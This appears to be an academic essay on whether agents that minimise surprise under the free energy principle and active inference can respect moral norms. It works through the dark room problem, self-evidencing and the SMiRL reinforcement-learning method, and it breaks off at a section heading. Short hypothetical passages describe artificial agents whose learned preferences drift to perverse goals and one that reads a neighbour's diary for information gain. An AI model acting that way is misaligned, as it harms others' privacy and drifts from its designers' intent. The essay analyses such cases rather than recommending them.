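# Surprise Minimisation and Ethics: Can an Agent That Only Reduces Prediction Error Respect Moral Constraints?

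## Surprise, prediction error and where an agent's preferences are written down

Surprise minimisation is the idea that an organism or a machine can regulate itself by keeping its experience close to what its own model of the world predicts. It comes mainly from the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators proposed as a theory of the brain and later extended to anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. A companion theory, active inference, holds that an agent reduces the mismatch between its model and its senses both by perceiving, which updates the model, and by acting, which changes its sensory input. Researchers have used active inference to model human choice, mental illness and the activity of neurons, and engineers have begun to build robots and software agents with it.

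Surprise concerns only the agent's own observations, but people judge conduct largely by what it does to others. Whether an agent that only minimises surprise would keep a promise, or leave a neighbour's food alone, therefore depends on what its model treats as expected and how that expectation got there. A single example, an agent in a room that is either warm or cold, is enough to explain the mathematics.

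### Surprise and prediction error

Surprise, or surprisal, is a number that belongs to an observation. Write o for the observation and P(o) for the probability that the agent's model gives to it. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, define surprise as the negative logarithm of that probability:

S(o) = −ln P(o)

With the natural logarithm, surprise is measured in nats. An observation with a probability of 1 under the model has zero surprise, and surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If the model gives "warm" a probability of 0.9 and "cold" 0.1, a warm reading has a surprise of 0.11 nats and a cold reading has 2.30 nats.

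Surprise in this sense is different from being startled, as *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley, 2015) warns. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards carries a surprise of about 156 nats, yet it startles nobody. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) identifies 18 mathematical definitions and sorts them by what they measure: a mismatch between prediction and observation, the probability that the environment has changed, a mismatch corrected for the agent's confidence, or the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Agents built on active inference seek the last quantity, called information gain, while they keep surprisal low, so an agent that "minimises surprise" in one sense may maximise it in another.

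Prediction error is the difference between what a model predicts and what the agent observes. It tracks surprise only under further assumptions. Suppose a model predicts a temperature, with its uncertainty forming a bell curve around that figure. Surprise then equals the squared error divided by twice the variance, plus a term that depends only on the variance. An error of two degrees contributes 2 nats if the model's standard deviation is one degree, but only 0.125 if it is four. Smaller errors therefore mean less surprise if the spread stays the same, but the same error contributes much more when the model is more confident. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, points out that the well-known picture of a brain passing prediction errors from one level to the next does not follow from the free energy principle alone. That picture also requires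 a hierarchical model, beliefs with a particular Gaussian form, a quadratic approximation and a particular method of optimisation.

### Free energy, and the two ways to close a gap

To compute P(o) exactly, an agent would have to add up every hidden state of the world that could have produced the observation. For any realistic model that sum is far too large. The agent can work instead with variational free energy, which needs only its generative model P(o, s), the joint probability of observations and hidden states s, and its current belief Q(s) about which state holds:

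F = Σ Q(s) ln( Q(s) / P(o, s) )

The sum runs over all hidden states. By the product rule of probability, P(o, s) = P(s|o) P(o). Put this into the formula, note that the beliefs Q(s) add up to one, and the free energy splits in two:

F = −ln P(o) + D( Q(s) ‖ P(s|o) )

Free energy is the sum of surprise and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the agent's belief and the belief that Bayes' rule would give it. This divergence cannot be negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, and the two are equal when the agent's belief matches the Bayesian one exactly. This is why *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) describes free energy as a tractable proxy for surprise.

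Now suppose the room has a heater, which the model says is on with probability 0.9. The room feels warm with probability 0.99 when the heater is on and 0.09 when it is off, so the overall probability of "warm" is still 0.9. The agent feels cold. If it continues to believe with probability 0.9 that the heater is on, its free energy is 4.15 nats, of which 2.30 are surprise and 1.85 are the divergence between its belief and the one Bayes' rule gives, which is that the heater is off with probability 0.91. Once the agent adopts that belief, the divergence vanishes and free energy drops to 2.30. It stays there because the room is still cold and cold is still improbable under the model.

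The agent can then change its model so that it expects cold, or change the world by turning the heater on. McGregor and his co-authors illustrate the choice with an agent that expects its arm to move left when the arm stays still. The agent may revise its expectation, contract the muscle harder, or do some of each and settle at what the arm can manage. They suggest the word "expectance" to cover both predictions and intentions, since in the formalism the two differ mainly in which variables change when expectation and reality disagree. The difference matters a great deal between people, because an agent that finds its neighbour's behaviour improbable could either get to know him better or lock the door on him.

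### Planning, and the preference that acts as a goal

Free energy scores an observation that has already arrived. To choose between plans, an agent needs a score for outcomes that are still to come, and active inference uses the expected free energy G of a plan π:

G(π) = D( Q(o|π) ‖ P(o|C) ) + average of H( P(o|s) )

The divergence is the *risk*. It measures how far the agent's forecast of its observations under the plan, Q(o|π), lies from its prior preference P(o|C), a probability distribution over outcomes that C labels as preferred. The other term is the *ambiguity*. It takes the entropy H, or average surprise, of the observations in each hidden state and averages it over the states the plan may lead to. Ambiguity is high when the agent could know the exact state of the world and still be unsure what it would observe, as with a faulty thermometer.

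The preference works as a goal because it stays fixed while the forecast changes. If the agent forecasts a cold room but prefers a warm one, it cannot close the gap by changing its beliefs about the room. It has to pick another plan. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, therefore give the two distributions different names, *forecast* and *target*. Older papers often wrote P(o) for both the preference and the probability that the generative model assigns to observations, which made the two easy to confuse.

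In software, the target can be a list of numbers. *pymdp* (2022), a Python library for active inference, scores the goal-directed part of a plan by multiplying the predicted observations by a "goal vector", which contains the logarithms of the preferences. For the room, that vector has two entries, −0.11 for warm and −2.30 for cold. The table below scores two plans for an agent with this preference and for an agent whose two probabilities someone has swapped.

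| Plan | Chance of warm | Ambiguity | Risk if the agent prefers warm | G if it prefers warm | Risk if it prefers cold | G if it prefers cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 2.22 | 2.28 |
| Heater off | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Lower scores are better. Active inference agents usually choose plans with probability proportional to exp(−G), so the first agent turns the heater on 88% of the time, and the second turns it off 88% of the time. Both have the same beliefs about heaters and follow the same rule.

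### Utility in another notation

Economists and computer scientists usually describe goals with a utility function U(o), a number for how good each outcome is. On a finite set of outcomes, any such function converts into a preference:

P(o) = exp(U(o)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(U(o)) over all outcomes

The surprise of an outcome under this preference is its negative log probability, −U(o) + ln Z. A plan's expected surprise is therefore minus its expected utility plus ln Z. Since Z is the same for every plan, the plan with the lowest expected surprise is the plan with the highest expected utility. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) derives this with an extra factor β, which multiplies the utility and sets how sharply the preference favours better outcomes. A preference can also be converted back into utilities.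 For example, preferred probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to a utility gap of ln 9, or about 2.20. The conversion works whatever the outcomes are, so a utility function that rewards another person's pain yields as well-formed a preference as one that rewards relief.

Gershman finds it odd at first to equate utility with log probability, because many probable things are bad. Someone born into poverty, for example, may be very likely to lack basic goods. He explains that free energy theorists stipulate the match, based on an evolutionary story in which ancestors who spent much time in bad states had fewer children, so their descendants came to treat such states as improbable. As long as utilities and probabilities coincide in this way, he regards the scheme as a notational variant of ordinary Bayesian decision theory. This seems right for expected surprise alone, but the full score G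 contains something more.

G can be rearranged as expected surprise under the preference minus expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about hidden states. In the table the two forms agree exactly, because each plan settles whether the heater is on and leaves nothing to find out. Suppose instead that the agent leaves the switch to a coin toss it cannot see. The chance of warmth is then 0.54, but the next reading will reveal a good deal about the heater, so 0.51 nats of expected information gain are subtracted from the plan's score. For the agent that prefers warm, the resulting score is 0.61, the same as for a plan with a 0.77 chance of warmth and nothing to learn. The agent will therefore accept a fairly large drop in the chance of warmth in order to learn more.

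Entropy also changes which plan the agent prefers. Suppose the agent observes the state of the room without error, so that ambiguity is zero and only risk remains. A plan that delivers warmth nine times in ten matches the preference perfectly and scores zero, so the agent prefers it to a plan that guarantees warmth, which scores 0.11. Sajid and colleagues stress that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, whereas an agent that matches a distribution spends time in states in proportion to their preferred probability. This difference shrinks as β grows. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that in the limit, when the agent knows how its actions change the world, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. The entropy terms then only break ties, in favour of varied future states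 and unambiguous observations. That result covers sequences fixed in advance. Rosas and colleagues note that plans that respond to what happens on the way generally require a recursive version of the calculation to be optimal beyond a single step.

When the agent observes the world imperfectly, some preferences are ruled out. Champion's group shows that the various formulas for expected free energy agree only if the target uses the same link between states and observations as the model. With the heater above, every mixture of "on" and "off" makes the room warm between 9% and 99% of the time, so a preference of 0.999 for warmth would be inadmissible. Both preferences in the table fall inside this range.

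### What "only reduces prediction error" can mean

People who say that a system only reduces prediction error may mean any of three things, and an argument that works for one can fail for the others.

Surprise minimisation may be a description of anything that persists. According to *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), a system that maintains its structure over time behaves *as if* it minimised free energy, provided that a statistical boundary separates it from its environment and that it can be described as having a model of what causes its sensory states. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle almost tautological and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which is not enough on its own to teach anyone how to throw a ball. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024)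 also starts from a tautology: a thing's most likely behaviour is the behaviour that best fits a model of how it behaves. A description this general applies to both a thief and the police officer chasing him, so it can hardly be used to distinguish good conduct from bad, and its proponents do not offer it for that purpose.

The phrase may instead refer to an agent with fixed prior preferences, like the agent in the heated room. Somebody, or natural selection, set the target before the agent began to act. McGregor's group gave its simulated creature a "desire" to reach one particular cell of a ring-shaped world and acknowledged that the choice was arbitrary. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) sets out the options for a maze. A *hard* preference places nearly all its probability on the final square, and a *soft* one spreads the probability more widely. Either kind can also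 include intermediate targets along the route. Because the probabilities must add up to one, outcomes compete, and a strong preference can outweigh a weak one. The experimenter sets all these preferences, and the agent's behaviour reflects them.

In a third kind of system, the agent learns from its own history which outcomes to count as expected. Sajid's team built agents that begin with no preference for reward in a simulated grid world and form preferences from the outcomes they meet. Such an agent comes to prefer the outcomes it manages to bring about. The team considers this an advantage because designers often specify rewards badly, but also notes that an agent may settle into a niche that looks perverse from outside, even reward-minimising. This can happen in the heated room. Suppose the agent keeps a tally that starts at nine warm days and one cold, and the heater then fails for 80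 days. The tally is now nine warm and 81 cold, so cold has a probability of 0.9 and a surprise of 0.11 nats. If the tally also serves as the preference, the agent leaves the heater off after it is repaired. The probabilities have swapped exactly as in the table, but through the agent's experience, without anyone changing them.

How easily this happens depends on where the preference is stored. Champion and colleagues keep it outside the generative model, as a separate target, so one can inspect it and hold it constant while the agent learns about the world. Da Costa and colleagues take the preferences from the world model itself, so the same data can change both what the agent believes and what it pursues. They see this as an opportunity, because an agent might learn what other people prefer by learning about their models. But it also makes the agent's goals depend on what it happens to have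 experienced.

### Three kinds of norm

"Expected" can mean what will probably happen or what somebody owes, as when a parent expects a child home by ten. The word can refer to at least three kinds of norm. A statistical norm describes what usually happens. A biological norm is what a living system needs, such as a body temperature near 37 degrees. Homeostasis keeps such variables within the range the system can survive. A moral norm concerns what an agent ought to do, including what it owes to others.

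Statistical, biological and moral norms can easily diverge. In an unheated tenement in January, a bedroom at five degrees may be usual, but also dangerous for an infant and a wrong on the part of the landlord. Blood feuds can be regular enough in a community for a good model to predict them. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger does something statistically rare and accepts a risk to her own body for a moral reason. A preference distribution can encode any of these norms. A probability of 0.9 for "warm" might come from a weather record, the needs of a body or a rule about what tenants are due, and the arithmetic that follows is the same in each case.

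The thesis of normative neutrality, which builds on this, is that the rule "minimise surprise" does not itself settle which outcomes are morally good, so the same rule can serve good or bad ends. On this view, the rule ranks plans against a distribution, and the moral content lies in that distribution, in the process that produced it and in any limits someone places on the agent's actions. A nurse and a torturer could both keep their surprise low, given suitable models. Agents that follow the rule can still have values and need not tend to behave badly, but under the thesis their values come from somewhere other than the rule. Opponents answer that a system that must keep itself in existence already has norms before anyone writes down a preference.

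## The dark room: does avoiding surprise explain self-regulation without values?

If a system that must maintain itself has norms of its own, surprise minimisation should help explain why an animal looks after itself. The best-known objection to the free energy principle is that it predicts the opposite. An animal that acted only to avoid surprise could shut itself in a dark, silent room, where nothing would contradict its predictions, and stay there until it starved. Real animals forage, play and explore. Defenders of the principle reply that a creature that needs food and warmth also expects them, and so finds the room surprising. This reply may explain self-regulation, or it may only assume the creature's needs and describe how the creature meets them.

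### The objection and the reply

Thornton, Friston and Clark wrote *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, starts from the fact that surprise depends on the probabilities an agent assigns. Someone who goes to a football match and finds the players running round the edge of the pitch can reduce his surprise by deciding he is at an athletics meeting. Thornton asks where such interpretations come from. If the agent has none, and takes its probabilities from the raw frequencies of its sensory data, its best strategy is to block out the data or move to the dullest place it can find. If it may have any interpretation at all, the dark room is no longer a problem, but the hypothesis that agents minimise surprise seems to be true by definition.

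He illustrates the second possibility with four imaginary robot camera operators at a football match. All of them minimise surprise, and each has a pink blob in the corner of its picture. The first robot has a model of the colours that light and solid objects usually produce in a stadium. Pink is slightly unlikely under that model, and the robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. The second has a model in which blobs are normal, so it does nothing. The third has a model in which untextured surfaces are improbable, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth has something like a human understanding of football and the world. It identifies the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

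Friston, the physicist, replies that the objection confuses two averages. One is the entropy of the sensory signal, H(s), which depends only on how much the signal varies. The other is the signal's average surprise under the agent's model m, which he writes H(s|m). A dark room reduces H(s) to zero, but the agent minimises H(s|m), so a creature whose model predicts a rich environment will find the room surprising and leave.

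Suppose a creature expects to spend 30% of its hours asleep in the dark, 50% walking about and 20% eating. The table compares three ways of life, using the measures from the heated room and assuming the creature observes its situation without error.

| Way of life | Entropy of the input | Average surprise | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the dark | 0.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Always walking | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
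| 30% dark, 50% walking, 20% eating | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.00 |

Friston's reply works here, since permanent darkness would surprise the creature more than an ordinary day. But if the creature minimises only average surprise, it does even better by walking forever and never eating. To get it to eat, we can either score plans by risk, which rewards a match with the whole distribution, or let its expectations depend on what has happened so far, so that a creature that has walked all morning expects lunch. Friston seems to have the second approach in mind when he says that a model of a changing world must include movement through changing sensory states.

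If the creature instead expected darkness 90% of the time, the dark room would suit it. Friston accepts this and gives the example of animals that evolved to live in caves. He says that dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist", and that the tautology is deliberate, as it is in natural selection. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith has repeated the objection more recently, and a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives him much the same answer. Models differ between species and between individuals, so one has to work out case by case what an agent minimises.

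Part of the disagreement arises because "minimise prediction error" can describe two different procedures. In one, somebody translates the agent's preferences into optimistic beliefs, and the agent then acts as it believes it will act. This agent pursues goals in the ordinary way and has no particular reason to seek out a dark room. In the other, the agent plans ahead to make its future observations easy to predict. It might read a textbook to improve its predictions, but it might also lock itself in a dark room. Friston's reply works for the first agent, because its optimistic beliefs supply the goal. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar point mathematically. Free energy without preferences is lowest where the agent's beliefs best fit the world. Adding preferences moves the minimum towards the outcomes the agent prefers, which is why a human being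 leaves the dark room.

### Curiosity

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* points out that leaving a dark room is different from exploring the world outside. A creature that expects daylight could avoid the dark and still spend its life in one dull, sunny corner. *The Problems with Prediction* illustrates the difficulty with an example from Gershman and Daw. If a wolf eats deer only because its ancestors habitually did, a sudden glut of deer might not lead it to eat more than usual, whereas a well-adapted wolf would presumably take advantage of the glut.

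Seth, Millidge and colleagues answer in *Curious Inferences* that an agent has to keep its free energy low over the long term, so it must consider the expected free energy of whole sequences of actions. Expected free energy is lower for actions expected to yield information, so an agent may accept more prediction error now to understand its surroundings better later. They stress that the information term follows from the mathematics once the agent plans over time, rather than being added by hand. They also point to testable predictions, such as where people will move their eyes.

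Information gain explains well why an agent would explore an unfamiliar place, but it does less to explain why the agent keeps going out. An animal that already knows its territory has little left to learn there, so information gain gives it hardly any reason to look for food. To do that, it needs to expect to eat, or in plainer language, to want to eat.

### Hunger as a prediction

The philosopher Colin Klein noticed that hunger does not by itself explain why someone who only minimises prediction error would leave a dark room, because hunger she has predicted produces no error. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes his description of a person who lies there with eyes shut and predicts, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Under the theory, she gets up only if she predicts that she will be fed and keeps predicting it despite mounting evidence that she is not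 eating.

Sun and Firestone point out that a thirsty agent that predicts it will drink can remove the mismatch by finding water or by predicting that it will not drink, and the second is often easier. Treating the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" as unrevisable would block the second option, but Klein observes that people do revise it when the water is unsafe, on a religious fast or during a hunger strike. It is also unclear how a prediction that evidence cannot change could come to include these exceptions, since people learn about fasting rituals from experience. With enough exceptions, the prediction would only describe whatever people do.

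Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, respond that an agent holds some predictions more firmly than others. In their theory, each prediction has a *precision*, the inverse of its variance, which measures the agent's confidence in it. The agent's estimate is an average of its prior expectation and the sensory evidence, weighted by their precisions. Suppose it expects a blood sugar level of 5 and its senses indicate 3. If the expectation is nine times as precise as the sensory evidence, the estimate is 4.8. The agent still "believes" that its blood sugar is nearly normal, and it can remove the remaining error only by eating. If the sensory evidence is nine times as precise, the estimate is 3.2, and the agent has more or less accepted that it is starving.

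This explains the hunger striker rather well. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that her political expectations have temporarily acquired higher precision than the signals from her stomach. If a child who sees herself as a maths whiz does badly, that expectation may lose precision and change from a goal into an ordinary belief that experience can correct. They say some precisions are innate, while others come from repeated action or from parents and peers.

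But the explanation now rests on the nine-to-one ratio. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describe optimism as a tendency to predict favourable outcomes such as full bellies and adequate hydration. Knowing which outcomes are favourable requires knowing what the body needs. An agent that confidently expected an empty stomach would follow the same rule for mixing expectation and evidence, and would starve. Van de Cruys and colleagues acknowledge that everything follows from minimising long-term prediction error *once* one has specified an organism and its niche, and so "seeded" it with expectations about the states it should inhabit.

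In the 2012 dialogue, Clark asks Friston where that organism came from. Friston answers that it evolved, and he treats evolution as free energy minimisation on a longer timescale. In his view, each creature is a model of its environment, and natural selection favours those with the lowest average surprise. Clark objects that this comparison requires first choosing a niche and a period over which to average, and that a single wood supports many well-adapted species. Friston replies that every creature has the same task, keeping free energy low over time, and that one could in principle rank the woodland creatures by the entropy of their sensations.

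Clark's argument is the stronger one, at least about needs. Owls and voles can both keep to their characteristic states for generations in the same wood, although owls need to eat voles and voles need to escape. Their needs come from different evolutionary histories, and a ranking by entropy would not show whose needs should prevail. The reply to the dark room problem therefore explains how a creature regulates itself once its needs are in the model. It relies on natural selection, which favours whatever leaves descendants, to explain the needs themselves.

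### Can the principle explain too much?

Sun and Firestone compare the reply with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed to people who make music in private or talk to themselves, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky thought this was either false or so elastic that it could explain anything. Self-prediction may be open to the same charge. On this account, people leave dark rooms because they predict they will not stay in them, dance because they predict they will not keep still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds.

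Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that the usual explanation of charity is circular too, since it says that people do charitable things because they want to act charitably. They believe their approach can go further because it includes a Bayesian account of how people learn their goals. That is a reasonable defence of the theory as psychology. But a boy raised among people who avenge every insult can acquire precise expectations about his own conduct in the same way as a boy whose parents give to the poor. The theory may explain how each boy came by his goals, but it gives neither a reason to change them.

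Defenders of the principle partly agree with its critics about how much it explains by itself. Seth and colleagues call it a framework rather than a testable hypothesis, and think its value lies in the specific models that researchers build with it. *The Problems with Prediction* adds that biologists do not reject natural selection merely because "the fittest survive" sounds like a definition. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, finds the predictive coding solutions to the dark-room problem either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. He thinks the free energy principle might escape the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of the world. In a later letter, Klein compares theories of the brain with theories of grammar. Several grammars may generate the right sentences, but a grammar is still wrong if speakers do not produce sentences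 that way. Brains have limited space, time and energy, so an account of motivation also has to describe a mechanism that works within those limits.

Klein's demand seems fair. If two theories predict that a thirsty person drinks, and one attributes this to a desire and the other to a prediction that resists revision, we can only choose between them by examining the mechanism. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, ask whether the problem may be a legacy of cognitivism, the tradition that treats the mind as a builder of inner representations. An agent that aims to represent the world accurately has good reason to choose surroundings that are easy to represent. If its model instead serves to maintain its body, representing a dark room accurately is of little use. This removes much of the puzzle, but it again relies on the agent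 having a body to maintain.

### What kind of value is the inverse of surprise?

Friston has gone further than claiming that animals avoid surprising states. Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *The utilitarian brain*, quote his statement from 2010 that "value is inversely proportional to surprise". He explains that a phenotype, meaning the characteristic form and behaviour of a kind of organism, is more likely to be in a state the more valuable that state is. "Inversely proportional" is loose wording, because the formula that fits the explanation makes value the *negative* of surprise:

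V(s) = −S(s) = ln P(s|m)

A state that the phenotype occupies half the time has a value of −0.69, and one it occupies 1% of the time has a value of −4.61. Friston also defines the evolutionary value of the whole phenotype as its negative surprise averaged over all its states, which is minus their entropy. A creature that keeps to a small set of states therefore has a higher evolutionary value than one that moves through many.

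In this sense, a state has high value if it is probable for a kind of creature that has lasted, much as a biologist might say that salt water is good for cod. Moral value is different, and so is much of what people care about. A young cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest, so being alone in another bird's nest is highly probable for cuckoos and has high value by this measure. A woman may sleep for a third of her life and never pull a child out of a river, but few people would conclude that sleeping is more valuable than saving the child.

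Hemmatian and colleagues argue that identifying value with probability fails even for ordinary decisions. A routine cancer test will usually find nothing, since most samples are healthy. Doctors still want a test that rarely misses a tumour, even if it gives more false alarms, because a missed tumour can kill and a false alarm usually means only another test. Researchers customarily make the opposite choice, accepting a false positive 5% of the time but a false negative up to 20% of the time, because a spurious discovery wastes more effort than a missed one. Both policies depend on how bad each error would be, and probabilities alone would not produce them. People have also risked their lives for political ideals that they thought had almost no chance of success.

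Hemmatian's group sees two difficulties with the reply that evolution has led people to "expect" health or a better society in some deeper sense. First, a student may think she will most likely fail an exam and study because she wants to pass, so her desire still differs from her forecast. Second, if "expectation" is broadened to cover every desire, no experiment could count against the theory.

Hemmatian and colleagues' criticism is strongest against the claim that value *is* probability. They acknowledge that it does not refute agents that keep a separate preference distribution, and they regard such models as promising. But these models avoid the criticism by taking value as an input. Friston's equation then gives a way to write a value down, as the conversion between utilities and preferences does, without determining what the value should be.

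### From staying alive to owing something

A more ambitious argument tries to derive norms from existence. In the free energy literature, an organism behaves as though it believed it would continue to exist and acted to find evidence for that belief. According to *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022), the philosopher Jakob Hohwy calls this "self-evidencing". Hohwy has used the idea to argue that, under the free energy principle, being subject to norms is part of what it is to be a self-organising system.

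His argument starts with a problem about learning. People can train an algorithm to recognise dogs by giving it labelled pictures, but the algorithm must understand the labels correctly. Suppose a sheep in bad light triggers its response to dogs. This could be a mistake about a sheep, or the correct use of a strange concept that covers both dogs and badly lit sheep. A human teacher can correct the algorithm, but then we have to explain how the teacher came to understand the label. So eventually some system must be able to get things wrong by its own standard.

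Hohwy finds this standard in the conditions under which a self-organising system exists. For such a system, existing over time means returning to a limited range of low-surprise states instead of dispersing like a drop of ink in water. To stay in those states, the system has to minimise free energy, which brings its beliefs closer to those Bayes' rule prescribes. A belief that stays far from the Bayesian one is an error by the system's own standard. The same reasoning applies to action. A creature whose model includes staying warm can rank its options by expected free energy, and going out in the snow without a coat will rank near the bottom. Hohwy considers this an analysis of the concept of existence for self-organising systems, so he supports it with mathematics and conceptual argument rather than experiments.

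If the argument works, it gives the creature a norm that is more than statistical, because the creature can fail to meet it by misjudging its surroundings or picking a plan that will kill it. These are failures whether or not anyone observes them. But the norm concerns only the creature's own model and its own survival. A tapeworm that absorbs its host's food and a doctor who treats the host both satisfy it, since both keep themselves in their characteristic states. A tapeworm fails by this standard if it goes hungry, but not if it makes its host ill, provided the host lives long enough.

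Depending on others gives an agent an interest in keeping them useful, but that is not enough to ground morality. A doctor relies on colleagues, patients and a functioning town, so she often has to take care of them in order to take care of herself. But a tapeworm depends on its host even more completely, without any moral concern for it, and a farmer can have an interest in keeping his cattle useful up to the day he slaughters them. The interest also ends when the dependence does, so a doctor who treats a dying stranger, from whom she can expect nothing, would need some other reason.

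A better explanation may start from what a person counts as part of herself. People can come to see honesty or kindness as part of who they are, and then struggle to remain the same person after betraying those values. The hunger striker is an extreme case because she harms her body to maintain her political identity. But self-maintenance is moral on this account only when the self being maintained includes moral commitments. A gangster may see never forgiving an informer as part of who he is, and he will maintain that identity in the same way.

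### Concerns that belong to a living body

Enactive cognitive scientists, who explain the mind through the activity by which living bodies keep themselves going, would say that something is still missing. A living cell is a network of processes that would each break down without the others, and the cell dies unless it keeps renewing them. Kiverstein and colleagues call this *autonomy* under *precarious* conditions. They add *adaptivity*, the ability to detect when the limits of survival are getting close and to change course in time. A bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison has both, so some events are good for it and others bad, whatever an observer thinks.

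The free energy formalism also applies to things that have nothing at stake. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam gradually synchronise, and the formalism can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference and distinguish it from "adaptive" active inference, in which a system plans its actions using expected free energy. They think the second kind could give enactive scientists the formal tools they have lacked.

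Several critics doubt that the two approaches fit together. Di Paolo and colleagues point out that organisms go through irreversible changes, such as metamorphosis, whereas a system that keeps returning to the same steady state soon loses all trace of its history. Aguilera and colleagues argue that the mathematics applies only when system and environment influence each other symmetrically, but an organism actively adjusts its relation to its surroundings. Kathryn Nave questions the formalism's statistical boundary around a system. Organisms constantly replace their material, so the modeller must know how an organism is organised before locating its boundary. The formalism would then presuppose the self-production it was supposed to explain.

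Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too early to give up. They suggest that an organism's processes could each have a statistical boundary and keep one another within their expected states. They also suggest that a system that balances exploration against reward need not settle into a fixed state. As a model of self-sustaining behaviour, though not of a body that produces itself, they describe a simulated bacterium that learns to move up a chemical gradient by minimising expected free energy. They admit that much of the formal work remains.

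The outcome of this dispute has limited bearing on ethics. If the critics are right, a living thing's concerns come from its precarious body, and a program does not acquire them by minimising free energy. If Kiverstein and colleagues are right, the formalism can describe such concerns, but they are still the organism's own, and they are not always good for it. A smoking habit, for instance, can sustain itself through the same kind of loop while damaging the smoker's lungs. Kiverstein and colleagues mention that people can detach themselves entirely from their own concerns when they think about moral and political values. They cite an enactive account of how this ability might develop from bodily skill but do not discuss it further. Moral norms seem to require this detachment, which a norm of self-maintenance does not supply.

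### Strong and weak neutrality

The strong thesis of normative neutrality is that the rule "minimise surprise" has no bearing on what an agent pursues. The weak thesis is that the rule favours stability and information but does not determine the agent's moral ends.

The strong thesis may hold for a bare rule about expected surprise with freely chosen preferences, but it fails for active inference agents and for creatures that have to survive. Thornton's robots and the comparison with Skinner seem to support the thesis, because a rule that fits every behaviour excludes none. Clark replies to Thornton that the robots' probabilities are arbitrary only as long as nothing depends on them. Selection would soon remove the robots that crash into barriers. The conversion of utilities into preferences also seems to support the thesis, because it works for good and bad goals alike, but it covers only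 expected surprise and omits the information-gain term in expected free energy. Hohwy's argument counts against the thesis as well, since it gives self-organising systems a standard of accuracy and persistence.

Refuting the weak thesis would require showing that an agent cannot remain stable and well informed without respecting others, and none of these arguments comes close to doing so. The tapeworm, the cuckoo and the gangster are counterexamples to that claim, and evolution produced the first two. Hemmatian and colleagues also in effect support the weak thesis, because if utility does not reduce to expectation, an agent's values must come at least partly from something other than expectation.

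Even if the rule is weakly neutral, it can push an agent towards particular actions, some of them wrong. Suppose that two plans have the same expected surprise under an agent's preferences, but one involves reading a neighbour's diary and is expected to yield half a nat more information. Under the usual rule for choosing between plans, the agent will read the diary 62% of the time. If its designer gave it a preference for privacy that added half a nat of expected surprise to that plan, the agent would still read the diary half the time.

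## Agents trained only to avoid surprise in games and balancing tasks

Researchers have trained software agents whose sole aim is to avoid surprise. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known method, SMiRL, short for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, which programmers usually give for winning a game or finishing a task. A SMiRL agent earns reward only for being in familiar situations.

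### How SMiRL works

Each episode, or play of the game, starts with a fresh record. As the agent acts, the program fits a simple probability model to the states it has met so far in that episode. When a new state s arrives, the agent receives its log probability under the model as a reward:

r = ln p(s | θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The reward is minus the surprise, so a familiar state gives a higher reward than a strange one. The program then adds the new state to the record and refits the model before the next step. Over many episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase the total reward.

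In Tetris, the model is a list of how often each square of the board has been filled. If a square was filled in two of the last 20 boards, finding it filled again has a surprise of 2.30 nats and finding it empty has a surprise of 0.11. The program adds up the surprise over all the squares. For continuous quantities, such as the angles of a robot's joints, the model can use a bell curve for each one.

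The same state can earn a low reward early in an episode and a high one later, because the record has changed. The policy therefore receives the parameters θ and the number of steps taken, along with the current state. This lets the agent learn that its present actions affect what counts as familiar later.

An agent that minimises total surprise over its remaining steps can have a reason to accept more surprise for a while. Suppose it stands next to a noisy machine that causes 1.5 nats of surprise per step. It could spend five steps crossing an unfamiliar corridor, at 4 nats per step, to reach a quiet room with only 0.2 nats per step. With 50 steps left, the total is 75 nats if it stays and 29 if it crosses. With ten steps left, the total is 15 nats if it stays and 21 if it crosses. Crossing reduces total surprise if at least 15 steps remain.

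A SMiRL agent forms its preferences from its own history, which restarts with each episode. It has no separate goal that a designer could inspect, because that history serves as both its model and its goal.

### Tetris, Doom and a falling robot

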